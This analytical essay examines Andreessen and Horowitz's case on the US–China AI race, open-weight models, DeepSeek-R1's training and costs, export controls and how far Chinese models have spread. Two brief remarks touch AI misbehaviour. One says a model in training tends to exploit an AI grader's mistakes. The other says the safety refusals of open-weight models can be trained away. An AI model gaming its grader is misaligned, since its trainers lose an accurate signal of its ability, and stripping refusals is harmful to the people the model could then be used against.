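# Andreessen and Horowitz on the US–China AI race, open models and DeepSeek

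## The argument before DeepSeek, 2023 to 2024

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are American technology investors who argue that the United States is in an AI race with China, that American rules on AI could cause it to lose, and that freely available American models help it win. They made most of this case in essays, interviews and statements to politicians in 2023 and 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek gave them their best-known example by releasing its R1 model in January 2025.

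Andreessen co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, as a student and later co-founded Netscape, where Horowitz was a manager. In 2009 the two founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which puts investors' money into young companies in return for shares. By the end of 2023 those companies included OpenAI, which keeps its leading models private, and Mistral, a French company that gives some of its models away. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, whose Llama models were then the best-known American models that anyone could download.

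Meta and Mistral give away their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until a model predicts text well. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it by training it further. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. Andreessen and Horowitz use the term "open source AI", though the training data and much of the code often stay private. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send in their questions, so the company can refuse a customer, correct a fault or switch the model off. The company can still release the weights later, but it cannot then take them back or keep these controls, because the copies sit on other people's machines and a corrected version does not change them.

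### The essay, the Senate and the "Little Tech Agenda"

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) mostly discusses other people's fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, spread hate speech and take jobs. Near the end, Andreessen writes that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance." He argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling the population, and that it intends to export that tool wherever it builds 5G networks, lends money under its Belt and Road programme or supplies apps such as TikTok. For the response, he borrows Ronald Reagan's line on the Cold War, "We win, they lose."

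The essay closes with a five-part plan. Big AI companies should build as fast as they can, but without regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to shut out competitors. Startups should have the same freedom, with no government help. "Open source AI" should "freely proliferate" with no regulatory barriers at all. Governments and companies should use AI to defend against criminals and terrorists who use it. The private sector, the scientific establishment and governments should work together to make Western AI dominant globally, "including ultimately inside China itself".

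The plan does not explicitly link its item on open models to its item on China. In the essay, Andreessen favors openness because students can learn from open models and everyone gets access. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, asked him a few weeks later, in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, whether the two aims were in tension. Andreessen replied that Chinese spies were so good that Beijing probably got "nightly updates of everything anyway". This was an argument that openness would do no harm, not yet that it would be an advantage.

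Marc Andreessen told senators on 24 October 2023 that overbearing rules risked ceding leadership in AI to China, and he asked that open source stay unregulated. His statement was for one of the closed "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held for senators.

By then Andreessen knew how well the China argument worked. In July 2023 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he could have two conversations with the "exact same person" in Washington (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). In one, the government disliked the technology companies and wanted to damage them. Once he brought up China, the same official wanted American AI companies to succeed. Thompson had remarked, half apologising for the cynicism, that the China passage seemed written to resonate in Washington. The argument may still be right, but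 officials this receptive to it are unlikely to press for evidence.

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) added the claim that startups, which they call "Little Tech", are the vanguard of American technological supremacy. If that is right, rules that only a large company can afford to obey weaken the country as well as the startup. They named China once, in a call for a "whole-of-government program" to help American technology companies abroad against "a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU". A year earlier, Andreessen had wanted startups to get no government assistance. They did not mention open source, but a later a16z policy text connected it to startups, arguing that open models narrow the gap in power between major institutions and "scrappy upstarts", who can build on what already exists.

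### The steps, and what holds them up

Neither man has laid the argument out as a list. Put together from these texts, it runs roughly as follows.

1. AI will decide which countries hold economic and military power.
2. China will develop AI as fast as it can, whatever the United States does.
3. Rules on AI in the United States slow American companies down, startups most of all.
4. Openly available American models strengthen the American side.

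The United States should therefore keep its rules light and leave open models alone.

To argue that AI is the source of national power, Andreessen and Horowitz point to the American twentieth century, when, they say, technology, wealth and military strength fed one another. That history is a decent reason to expect AI to matter a great deal, but a weaker reason to think that a lead of some months in language models decides which country is stronger. By late 2024 the two men were themselves worried about hardware. The show notes to their podcast *AI, Robotics & the New Global Arms Race* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) describe American strength in software and China's growing dominance in hardware, above all in drones. A lead in models would not by itself give the United States the factories to build them.

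Andreessen gave the most documentation for his claim about China. He linked to a translation of China's 2017 AI development plan, reporting on Chinese surveillance, and material on the "Digital Silk Road", Beijing's programme of exporting networks and related technology. These sources support what he wrote about Chinese ambitions, but he offered no evidence that China would press on regardless of what Washington did. A government can badly want to lead and still slow down if its rival does, or agree to limits that it can verify.

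His evidence that American rules would do harm is an analogy with banking. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and he wrote that those banks had since become much larger. If the law did cause that growth, it would show that regulation can favour big companies over small ones, which is a real worry, but it would not show a whole national industry falling behind a foreign one.

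The main American measure of the period, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, also gave Andreessen little evidence of harm. It required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Three months later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that the order's direct commands were "quite benign", but complained that it let some fifteen agencies claim authority over AI in undefined ways. By July he was harsher. Fortune (2024) quoted him saying that the order would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few companies able to comply. He and Horowitz also recalled White House officials telling them that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to mathematics, though theirs is the only account of that meeting.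 In 2024 the two men were predicting damage from federal rules, perhaps correctly, but neither had measured a delay.

That leaves the claim that open models help America, which had the thinnest support of all in 2023.

The founders' financial interests are relevant because so much rests on their judgement. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay line by line, objected that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although "the more AI succeeds the more *he* gets paid". Andreessen had divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who believe in the cause, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it, and had counted people paid to warn about AI as probable Bootleggers. By that test, an investor in AI companies is probably one too. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, made a similar charge against the firm's politics and noted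 that it had given nearly $50 million to political committees. Most of that went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee, so the total is a poor measure of a16z's spending on AI policy.

Andreessen Horowitz has a real financial interest in open models as well as light regulation, because it owns shares in many startups and gains when they can build on free models. But its investments don't all favor openness, since OpenAI, also in the portfolio, has no obvious reason to welcome free competitors. Andreessen wrote in the same essay that impugning motives is not enough and that one has to consider the arguments on their merits, which applies to his own arguments too. His holdings are a good reason to give no weight to his unsupported claims about what regulation costs, but they have no bearing on what China's 2017 plan contains.

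### The claim that secrecy fails

Cowen also asked why open source mattered for national security in particular. Andreessen told Conversations with Tyler that, in the history of software, open source had generally turned out to be much more secure. One school of thought held that a company should hide its source code, the text that programmers write, so that attackers could not search it for flaws. Andreessen objected that the flaws are still there and that code is easy to steal: "You hire the janitorial staff to stick a USB stick into a machine". The thief then has a complete index of the weaknesses. Programmers who publish their code, he argued, must make it secure even against an enemy who has read it, and many more people look for its flaws.

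The part about theft applies well enough to weights, because they are a file that someone can carry out of the building. The largest of Meta's Llama 2 models has 70 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes and fit on a USB stick.

The argument about finding flaws is much weaker. A programmer can read source code and rewrite the faulty line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Outsiders find a model's faults mostly by trying it out, much of which they can do with a closed model, though having the weights lets them examine its internals and run tests that a company might block. Repair is different too. When an open-source project fixes a security hole, its users install the new version because the hole endangers them. But a dangerous ability in a model mostly endangers other people, so someone who wants help with a cyberattack will keep the old copy.

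Well-made encryption software stays secure after its code is published because its security depends on a separate key that remains secret. An open-weight model has no such key. Its refusals to help with, say, a weapon are part of the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Openness does make users more secure, since a hospital or a ministry can run the model on its own machines without sending its data to a vendor or trusting the vendor to stay honest. But it doesn't protect the people someone might use the model against.

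A month after the on-stage Cowen interview, Vinod Khosla, who shared Andreessen's view of China, opposed the claim about theft. Khosla's venture firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019. On 2 March 2024 he defended the company on X against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source". Confino (2024) reproduced the posts in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*. "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" Khosla asked. He added that AI was "more serious for national security" and that the United States was in a "tech economic war with China" that it must win.

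Andreessen replied the next day, accepting the comparison "for discussion". He wrote that if AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, OpenAI ought to have security vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. Instead, he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and he assumed China was getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* (Hetzner, 2024) quoted the conclusion he drew from this premise, "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized." Andreessen then posted, "Of course every part of this is absurd." He argued that AI "isn't nukes, it's math", that companies and open source developers of every size should be free to pursue it, and that the state should not take AI companies over.

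Andreessen demanded nationalisation to make Khosla's analogy look ridiculous. He was apparently sincere about the espionage claim in that demand, since he had told Stratechery the same thing without irony about eight months earlier. Khosla agreed that advanced AI needed protection and that the government should help provide it, and he did not defend the laboratories' security.

Khosla thinks the leaks can be fixed and Andreessen thinks they cannot, which seems to be their actual disagreement once the rhetoric is set aside.

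There is solid evidence that leaks happen. On 6 March 2024, days after the exchange, the US Justice Department announced an indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, for copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while he worked secretly with Chinese firms. But that case involved one engineer copying files over many months, and Andreessen gave no evidence for his much broader claim of nightly downloads of everything.

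Horowitz restated the claim in a 2025 talk at Columbia University. According to Columbia Business School's paraphrase, he dismissed the idea that secrecy can secure American leadership, since even the Manhattan Project could not prevent espionage. He added that models carry values, so the leader in open models gains cultural influence. In its show notes, *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a16z called secrecy a "delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. Nationality is poor evidence of spying. The Manhattan Project is a better example, but it also shows that imperfect secrecy can delay a rival. Soviet spies got the design, yet the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. Andreessen had allowed for such a delay with chips, telling Stratechery that if there were a way to keep China five years behind, "fair enough", although he expected China to find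 a way round eventually.

### China's own rules, and Llama in Chinese hands

China regulated generative AI before the United States did, with Interim Measures that took effect on 15 August 2023. Companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the Chinese public must keep the output in line with "core socialist values", and services able to sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The rules had some effect. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, after receiving official approval. This seems to count against the view that China will not restrain itself.

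A defender of Andreessen can answer that the measures exempt research and products that never reach the Chinese public, so laboratories could go on building. Censorship of the output also fits his picture of a state that wants AI for control. Both points are fair, but they weaken his warning that regulation hands the lead to China. If Chinese companies kept advancing under binding rules (and DeepSeek-R1 appeared seventeen months after these took effect), then binding rules do not in themselves lose a race, and the effect depends on which rules a country adopts. Andreessen makes a similar distinction himself. He told Conversations with Tyler that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology alone. That is an argument against particular American proposals, which is much narrower than his warning about regulation in general.

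The other objection is that an open American model is open to China as well. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had taken an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters and trained it further to make ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Some of the researchers were from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it could not stop people who already had the file. It also argued that a single outdated model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI.

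Meta was probably right about the scale. ChatBIT was a small model with a modest amount of extra training, and nothing in the report suggested that it changed what the Chinese army could do. Andreessen's reply, that China has everything anyway, fits the episode less well, because researchers with nightly access to the best American models would have had little reason to build on an old, small one. Stolen models might go to other teams, who would not publish papers about them. Still, in the one documented case from 2024, people with military ties used a model that an American company had given away.

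## DeepSeek-R1 and the "Sputnik moment", January 2025

On 20 January 2025, less than three months after the ChatBIT report, DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou laboratory backed by a Chinese hedge fund, and within days American companies were in turn building on a Chinese model. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI had launched the best-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, but kept its weights and training method private.

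### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, an open-weight model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, or fragment of text, which makes it much cheaper to train and run than its size suggests.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described how they taught it to reason, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. In mathematics, a simple program compared the final answer with the known solution; in programming, it ran the code against a set of tests. The model also earned credit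 for laying out its answer in the required format. The training algorithm then compared each score with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

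The researchers did not grade the reasoning itself. They also avoided using a second AI model to grade these answers, because a model in training tends to exploit such a grader's mistakes.

They first tried this without showing the model any human examples of reasoning. This trial version's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps. But its answers were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the researchers therefore added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, about 800,000 sample answers (mostly the model's own, with the wrong ones removed) and a final round of training for helpfulness and safety.

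DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. It trained six smaller models this way, four based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two on Meta's Llama. It released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. It did not release the training data.

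Guo and colleagues published these scores for R1 and o1:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
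| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China, so it did not test the two models side by side. The results still make sense. R1 is level with o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answer, and well behind in recalling facts, which training on such problems does little to improve. On 24 January, R1 also shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two unnamed models.

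### What the cost figures leave out

Press reports in January said DeepSeek built R1 for about $6 million, but that figure is for V3. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company calculated a cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It stated that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and test runs. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

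The January paper on R1 gave no cost. DeepSeek disclosed one during *Nature*'s peer review, heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reported: $294,000, at the same assumed rent. Of this, $202,000 went on the trial version, $10,000 on the sample answers and $82,000 on R1 itself. The sum excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model and the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. Adding V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million.

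That is cheap for a model of this quality. But it is the cost of one successful training run, so it isn't directly comparable to the billions that an American AI company spends in a year on its whole business, including failed experiments.

### Andreessen's posts and the fall in Nvidia's shares

On 24 January, Andreessen wrote on X that R1 was "one of the most amazing and impressive breakthroughs I've ever seen" and, "as open source, a profound gift to the world". On Sunday 26 January, he posted the line that newspapers repeated: "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, quoted it the next morning, as markets were about to open.

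Nvidia, the American company that makes most AI chips, lost 17% of its value that Monday, about $600 billion. Investors feared that if a good model needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. By then, DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's American download chart. A year later, *DeepSought* (Siegler, 2026) still called Nvidia's loss the largest one-day loss on record.

Soon afterwards, Andreessen explained his view at length on the podcast Invest Like the Best, in an episode titled *The Battle For Tech Supremacy*. In MD's abridged version for the outlet Bright Company, he was calmer than in his post. He said the United States still led in AI and that most of DeepSeek's ideas came from American and European research, some of it eighty years old. He was impressed by the engineering, and above all by DeepSeek's decision to publish it while OpenAI and Anthropic kept theirs secret. Users worried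 about sending data to China could run R1 on their own machines, on hardware costing about $6,000, or through an American host such as Microsoft or Amazon. He was also pleased that free copies would defeat the people who wanted to restrict AI.

He estimated that R1 had made reasoning about thirty times cheaper. This is close to the gap in list prices, which HeraldNet reported as 55 cents per million input tokens for R1 and $15 for OpenAI's service. But prices include a profit margin, and OpenAI had had little competition in reasoning models, so the gap in the two companies' running costs may have been much smaller.

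In the short term, Andreessen counted users and startups as winners, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia as losers. He expected nearly all of them to gain over time through the Jevons effect, in which something becomes so much cheaper that people can end up spending more on it in total because they use far more of it. He was right about Nvidia. Siegler noted that its shares had largely recovered within a couple of weeks, and it later became the first company worth $5 trillion.

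His partner Alex Rampell turned the praise into a political argument in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025). He wrote that American officials had feared open models because China would copy them, but now every American company wanted to copy a Chinese model. He predicted that R1 would make AI applications cheap and that American entrepreneurs would make the most of them under lighter rules than China's.

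Rampell has a point about the copying. A Chinese laboratory that can train a model this good does not depend on American weights, so keeping those weights private denies China less than officials might have hoped. But Chinese developers can also use free American models, as ChatBIT had shown. To establish an American advantage, he has to show that American companies make better use of free models than Chinese companies do. As evidence, he cited a fall in new Chinese startups from 51,302 in 2018 to about 260 in 2024, which he blamed on overregulation. Taken at face value, the fall is also a second sign, after China's 2023 rules on chatbots, that a heavily regulated country can keep up.

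### Was it a Sputnik moment?

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It weighed 184 pounds and did little but broadcast beeps, but the rocket that carried it came from a programme to build missiles that could reach the United States, and Americans panicked over how far behind they seemed to be. The government founded NASA within a year and put federal money into science teaching, and in 1969 American astronauts landed on the moon. Calling an event a Sputnik moment therefore implies that a rival has surprised the nation, that the rival is ahead, and that the nation should respond with a great effort.

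R1 came as a surprise, apparently in China too. Andreessen said in 2026 that DeepSeek was a hedge fund whose founder had decided to have his engineers build AI, not one of Beijing's chosen companies. But DeepSeek had hidden very little. Its V3 report, which gave a training cost of $5.576 million, had been public for a month before Nvidia's shares fell.

The claim that China was ahead is wrong. Sputnik was the first of its kind, whereas R1 roughly equalled o1, which OpenAI was already selling, and OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, in December. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, denied that R1 was a turning point. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, argued that R1 was technically no advance on existing models and that its real effect was on the economics of AI. That goes slightly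 too far, because DeepSeek had published a working recipe for something that OpenAI kept secret. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reported that other researchers were applying DeepSeek's methods to existing models and extending them beyond mathematics and programming.

That openness is the other big difference. The Soviet state kept its rocket designs secret and did not even name its chief designer. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, made this objection on X in the same week as Andreessen's post. He argued that Sputnik showed the Soviets could do something Americans could not, and that the Soviets did not share the plans. He compared R1 instead with Google's demonstration, two decades earlier, that a company could run an enormous service on cheap, ordinary computers. He thought people would have called it a good week for AI if an American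 university laboratory had released R1. Malik made the same guess, and both are probably right about the mood. But they set aside American officials' worry about whether China could build such a model at all, and who built R1 matters a great deal to that question.

In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, Zakaria wrote that the event was in some ways bigger than Sputnik. He noted that few people in 1957 believed the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than the American one, while DeepSeek was a private company. This seems a better argument than Andreessen's slogan. A state can put a satellite into orbit by concentrating its best people on one project, but the success of a private laboratory that nobody in government had picked suggests that skill in AI is widespread in China.

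The Sputnik analogy suits Andreessen and Horowitz badly as a model for a national effort. The US government responded to Sputnik by creating a new federal agency and spending a great deal of public money. Rampell described this response as an "expensive crash program", and then recommended open innovation and low regulatory burdens. The largest American project of January 2025, the $500 billion Stargate plan for data centres, was to run on private investment. President Trump had announced it on 21 January, before the alarm over DeepSeek began.

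Siegler defended a more modest version of the comparison. He argued that the United States was already close to reaching space in 1957 and that Sputnik gave it a push, just as R1 pushed American AI companies. They had settled on ever larger training runs and now had a reason to look harder at efficiency, which could help them even if DeepSeek was not ahead. Andreessen said in the podcast that Meta was taking DeepSeek's work apart to improve the next Llama.

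By January 2026 little of the panic was left. Siegler described the episode as "more of a hiccup", and found DeepSeek's app outside the top 500 in the American App Store. He quoted Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, calling the response "a massive overreaction in the West" and putting the best Chinese work about six months behind. Siegler also thought that DeepSeek had helped China take a lead in open models. Andreessen's explanation, on The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026), was that DeepSeek's success set off a race among Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, to win in open source, which would mean that the competition a Sputnik moment is supposed to start took place largely in China.

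### Did American rules let DeepSeek catch up?

Rampell blamed President Biden's 2023 executive order. He wrote that it had sought to constrain computing power and bar open source, and had "ended up just limiting America's lead".

The order did neither. It required reporting of training runs starting at 10^26 calculations and set no upper limit. It also asked the Commerce Department to study open weights, and in July 2024 the department advised against restricting them for the time being. That same month, Meta released what was then its largest Llama model.

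In any case, an American company could have built R1 without filing a report, because training it took far less computation than the reporting threshold. By a common rule of thumb, a training run takes six calculations per active weight for each token. V3 used 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a thirtieth of the threshold. R1's further training added only about 5% to the chip hours.

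Other rules are no better as an explanation. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for very large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most powerful models, but it issued the rule a week before R1 came out, exempted open weights, and gave companies until May to comply.

On the podcast, Andreessen passed on a theory, which he called unproven, that DeepSeek wrote so well in English because it had trained on pirated books that American companies did not dare to use. He warned that if courts forbade American companies to train on books, the United States might lose the AI race. DeepSeek does list e-books among V3's training data, without naming their source. But American companies were not all so cautious. In June 2025, a federal judge in California found that Anthropic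 had downloaded millions of books from LibGen, the pirate library Andreessen mentioned.

The secrecy that Andreessen complained about has simpler causes than the threat of regulation, though that threat may also have made American companies cautious. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning from users. Andreessen himself told the podcast that Google had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and left it unused for years because its own staff worried about safety. No law required either decision. When a16z claimed in 2026 that Biden-era policy had "locked American innovation behind walls", it was blaming the government for the companies' own choices.

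R1 therefore does not support the claim that American regulation gives China the lead. Only one American restriction of the period clearly affected DeepSeek, and it was meant to hold China back.

### The dispute over chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading chip with slower connections to other chips. It could legally sell the H800 in China until the administration tightened the rule a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s.

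Malik suggested that the ban may have made Chinese researchers more inventive, and Andreessen argued the same on the podcast. Andreessen granted that the controls hinder China in some ways, but said they had also forced Chinese engineers to do more with weaker chips. He added that they had given China a reason to build its own chip industry, which might one day compete with Nvidia worldwide, outside American control.

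The V3 report offers some support for the point about engineering. DeepSeek's programmers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit kind, and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. A company short of chips has good reason to do this, but so does one with plenty, since it can use the computing capacity it saves to train a larger model.

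Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, based his reply on that last fact. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of January 2025, he argued that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls steeply every year, and that V3 roughly fit that trend because it came close to American models seven to ten months older at a lower cost. He wrote that companies spend such savings on more capable models. He expected AI that is better than nearly all people at nearly everything to need millions of chips, and thought that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many. On this view, R1 made the controls more important. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, so he has a clear interest in the matter, as Andreessen does.

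These arguments conflict less than they seem to. A shortage of chips can make engineers more efficient and still limit what they can build. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been his problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. American laboratories could also read his team's papers and use the same methods on far more chips. Andreessen's forecast about Nvidia even supports Amodei's argument, because if cheaper AI makes people want more chips, a country that cannot buy them is at a greater disadvantage.

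Andreessen's argument about China's own chip industry is harder to answer, because it concerns the next decade and R1 has no bearing on it. The controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from domestic suppliers, although Beijing already had the ambition and was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022. R1 is also a poor test of the controls, since it ran on chips that Nvidia had been free to sell to China for a year. According to Siegler, the US and Chinese governments were still going back and forth in January 2026 over which Nvidia chips could enter China.

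Andreessen sounded less certain in the February 2026 episode of The a16z Show. He gave the argument that the controls deny China the best chips and the argument that they push it to build its own and eventually "leapfrog us", but he did not choose between them. He said of his firm, "We're not really active in chips that much."

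## Whose models the world will use, 2025 to early 2026

After R1, Andreessen and Horowitz talked less about which country would invent the best AI and more about whose models everyone else would run. In June 2025, Andreessen told the podcast host Jack Altman that AI was a two-horse race between the United States and China, and compared it with the Cold War. In its notes on the episode, *Marc Andreessen & Jack Altman* (2025), a16z called AI "the next computing platform" and "a test for Western civilization".

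A platform is something other people build their products on. The Cold War comparison fits competition between platforms in one way, because the United States and the Soviet Union competed to win over third countries as well as to build better weapons. But it fits the AI trade poorly, because by 2025 a fair number of American startups were building on Chinese models, whereas American companies had not made their products from Soviet parts.

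Horowitz was particularly concerned about open models. He warned that the United States had quickly fallen behind China in this field, according to Columbia Business School's November 2025 account of his talk. He wanted Americans to compete the way they always had: "We're an open society, which means everybody can contribute". He added, "We're not top down." But China, which he thought was winning through openness, is fairly top-down. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic relations with China, describes Chinese provinces offering cloud companies up to half off their power bills, and a government that subsidises the use of AI models. Openness in AI therefore does not seem to depend on an open society, though state help can't be the whole explanation for China's success, since DeepSeek was not one of Beijing's chosen companies.

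### The grid and the Linux example

Andreessen set out the possibilities most fully in February 2026, in a conversation with Jeetu Patel, the president of the network equipment maker Cisco, on The a16z Show. He suggested a grid, with the United States and China along one side and open and closed models along the other. He named few models himself, but those of the time fit like this:

| | United States | China |
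|---|---|---|
| Closed | GPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini | Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's largest model |
| Open-weight | Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss | DeepSeek, Kimi, most of the Qwen family |

He argued that if every model were closed, the contest would be simple. Only the United States and China are serious competitors, he said, and technology markets end up with a winner, so the world's 8 billion people would use either American or Chinese AI. He called the earlier dispute over Huawei's 5G equipment the opening salvo in that contest.

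Huawei is a poor guide to how long such a win would last, because AI models are often easier to replace than network equipment. Congress has set aside nearly $5 billion to help small American carriers physically remove and replace Chinese equipment. A company can often switch AI models by changing a few lines of code and retesting its product. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI products, unlike telephones, show few network effects, which arise when a product becomes more useful to each customer as others join. That is less true of open models, since developers share their altered versions. Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, so a newcomer looking for one that already does a particular job has a reason to start there.

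Andreessen said open models throw "a wrench into all of this". In the 1990s HP, IBM and others made good money from their own versions of Unix, an operating system. He called the arrival of Linux, a free system that works much like Unix, "an asteroid strike" on that industry's profits. Other companies gained because they could build on Linux without paying for it. He thought AI might go the same way, with open source as the platform rather than the United States or China.

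He added that open models can hurt closed ones without winning. Once a company publishes a model's weights, any hosting firm can run the model without having paid to train it. Competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of chips and electricity. A closed company whose model is no better then has to cut its price too, although it still has training costs to recover. According to Andreessen, the price drops to the cost of running the open model.

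Luong's figures suggest that it does not drop so far, or at least not at once. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot, both scored 47 on a general index of ability, but GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 per million tokens and Kimi cost $1.20. Kimi K2.5 was only days old, so prices had little time to adjust, and OpenAI's customers may have been paying for qualities that the index does not measure. The cost of a finished job also depends on how many tokens a model uses, and some models use many more than others. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared the cost of reaching similar performance and found OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's V3.1. Chinese models are often cheap, but some American ones are too, perhaps partly because of the pressure that Andreessen describes.

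His Linux outcome is hard to reconcile with another claim he made to Patel, that the world will end up on either American or Chinese AI. If open source can win with neither country as the platform, that claim is false as stated. Linus Torvalds began writing Linux in Finland, but its use on servers around the world doesn't raise concerns about reliance on Finnish software.

Andreessen could reasonably answer that a trained model is less neutral than an operating system. Programmers at rival companies write Linux together, and anyone can read its source code and continue developing it. An open-weight model comes from a single company, which usually keeps the training data private. Outsiders can modify the model, but to get a much better one they must pay for a new training run or wait for the company's next release, which may never come. Luong cites reports from late 2025 that Meta, the main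 American supplier of open models, might keep its next flagship model private.

A country whose businesses rely on Qwen depends on Alibaba for improvements, but Alibaba can't switch off the copies those businesses already have or read what they type into them. This is a much milder dependence than relying on a closed Chinese service, though the phrase "running on Chinese AI" covers both. The concerns that remain from Andreessen's either-or are who will supply the next version and what the makers have put into the current one.

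### How far Chinese models have spread

Much of the alarm about American startups rests on one number. In August 2025 *The Economist* quoted Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, on the startups that pitch to the firm: "there's an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model". Casado then explained on X that he meant only startups that use open models at all, which he put at 20 to 30% of the total. His estimate for all startups is therefore:

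- low: 0.80 × 0.20 = 16%
- high: 0.80 × 0.30 = 24%

The larger number continued to circulate. Seven months later, Luong wrote that, by an a16z partner's rough estimate, 80% of US startups build on Chinese models. That is between three and five times the share Casado had given. Even the corrected figure is one investor's impression of the companies that come to him for money, and a startup that uses Qwen for one task may use Claude for another.

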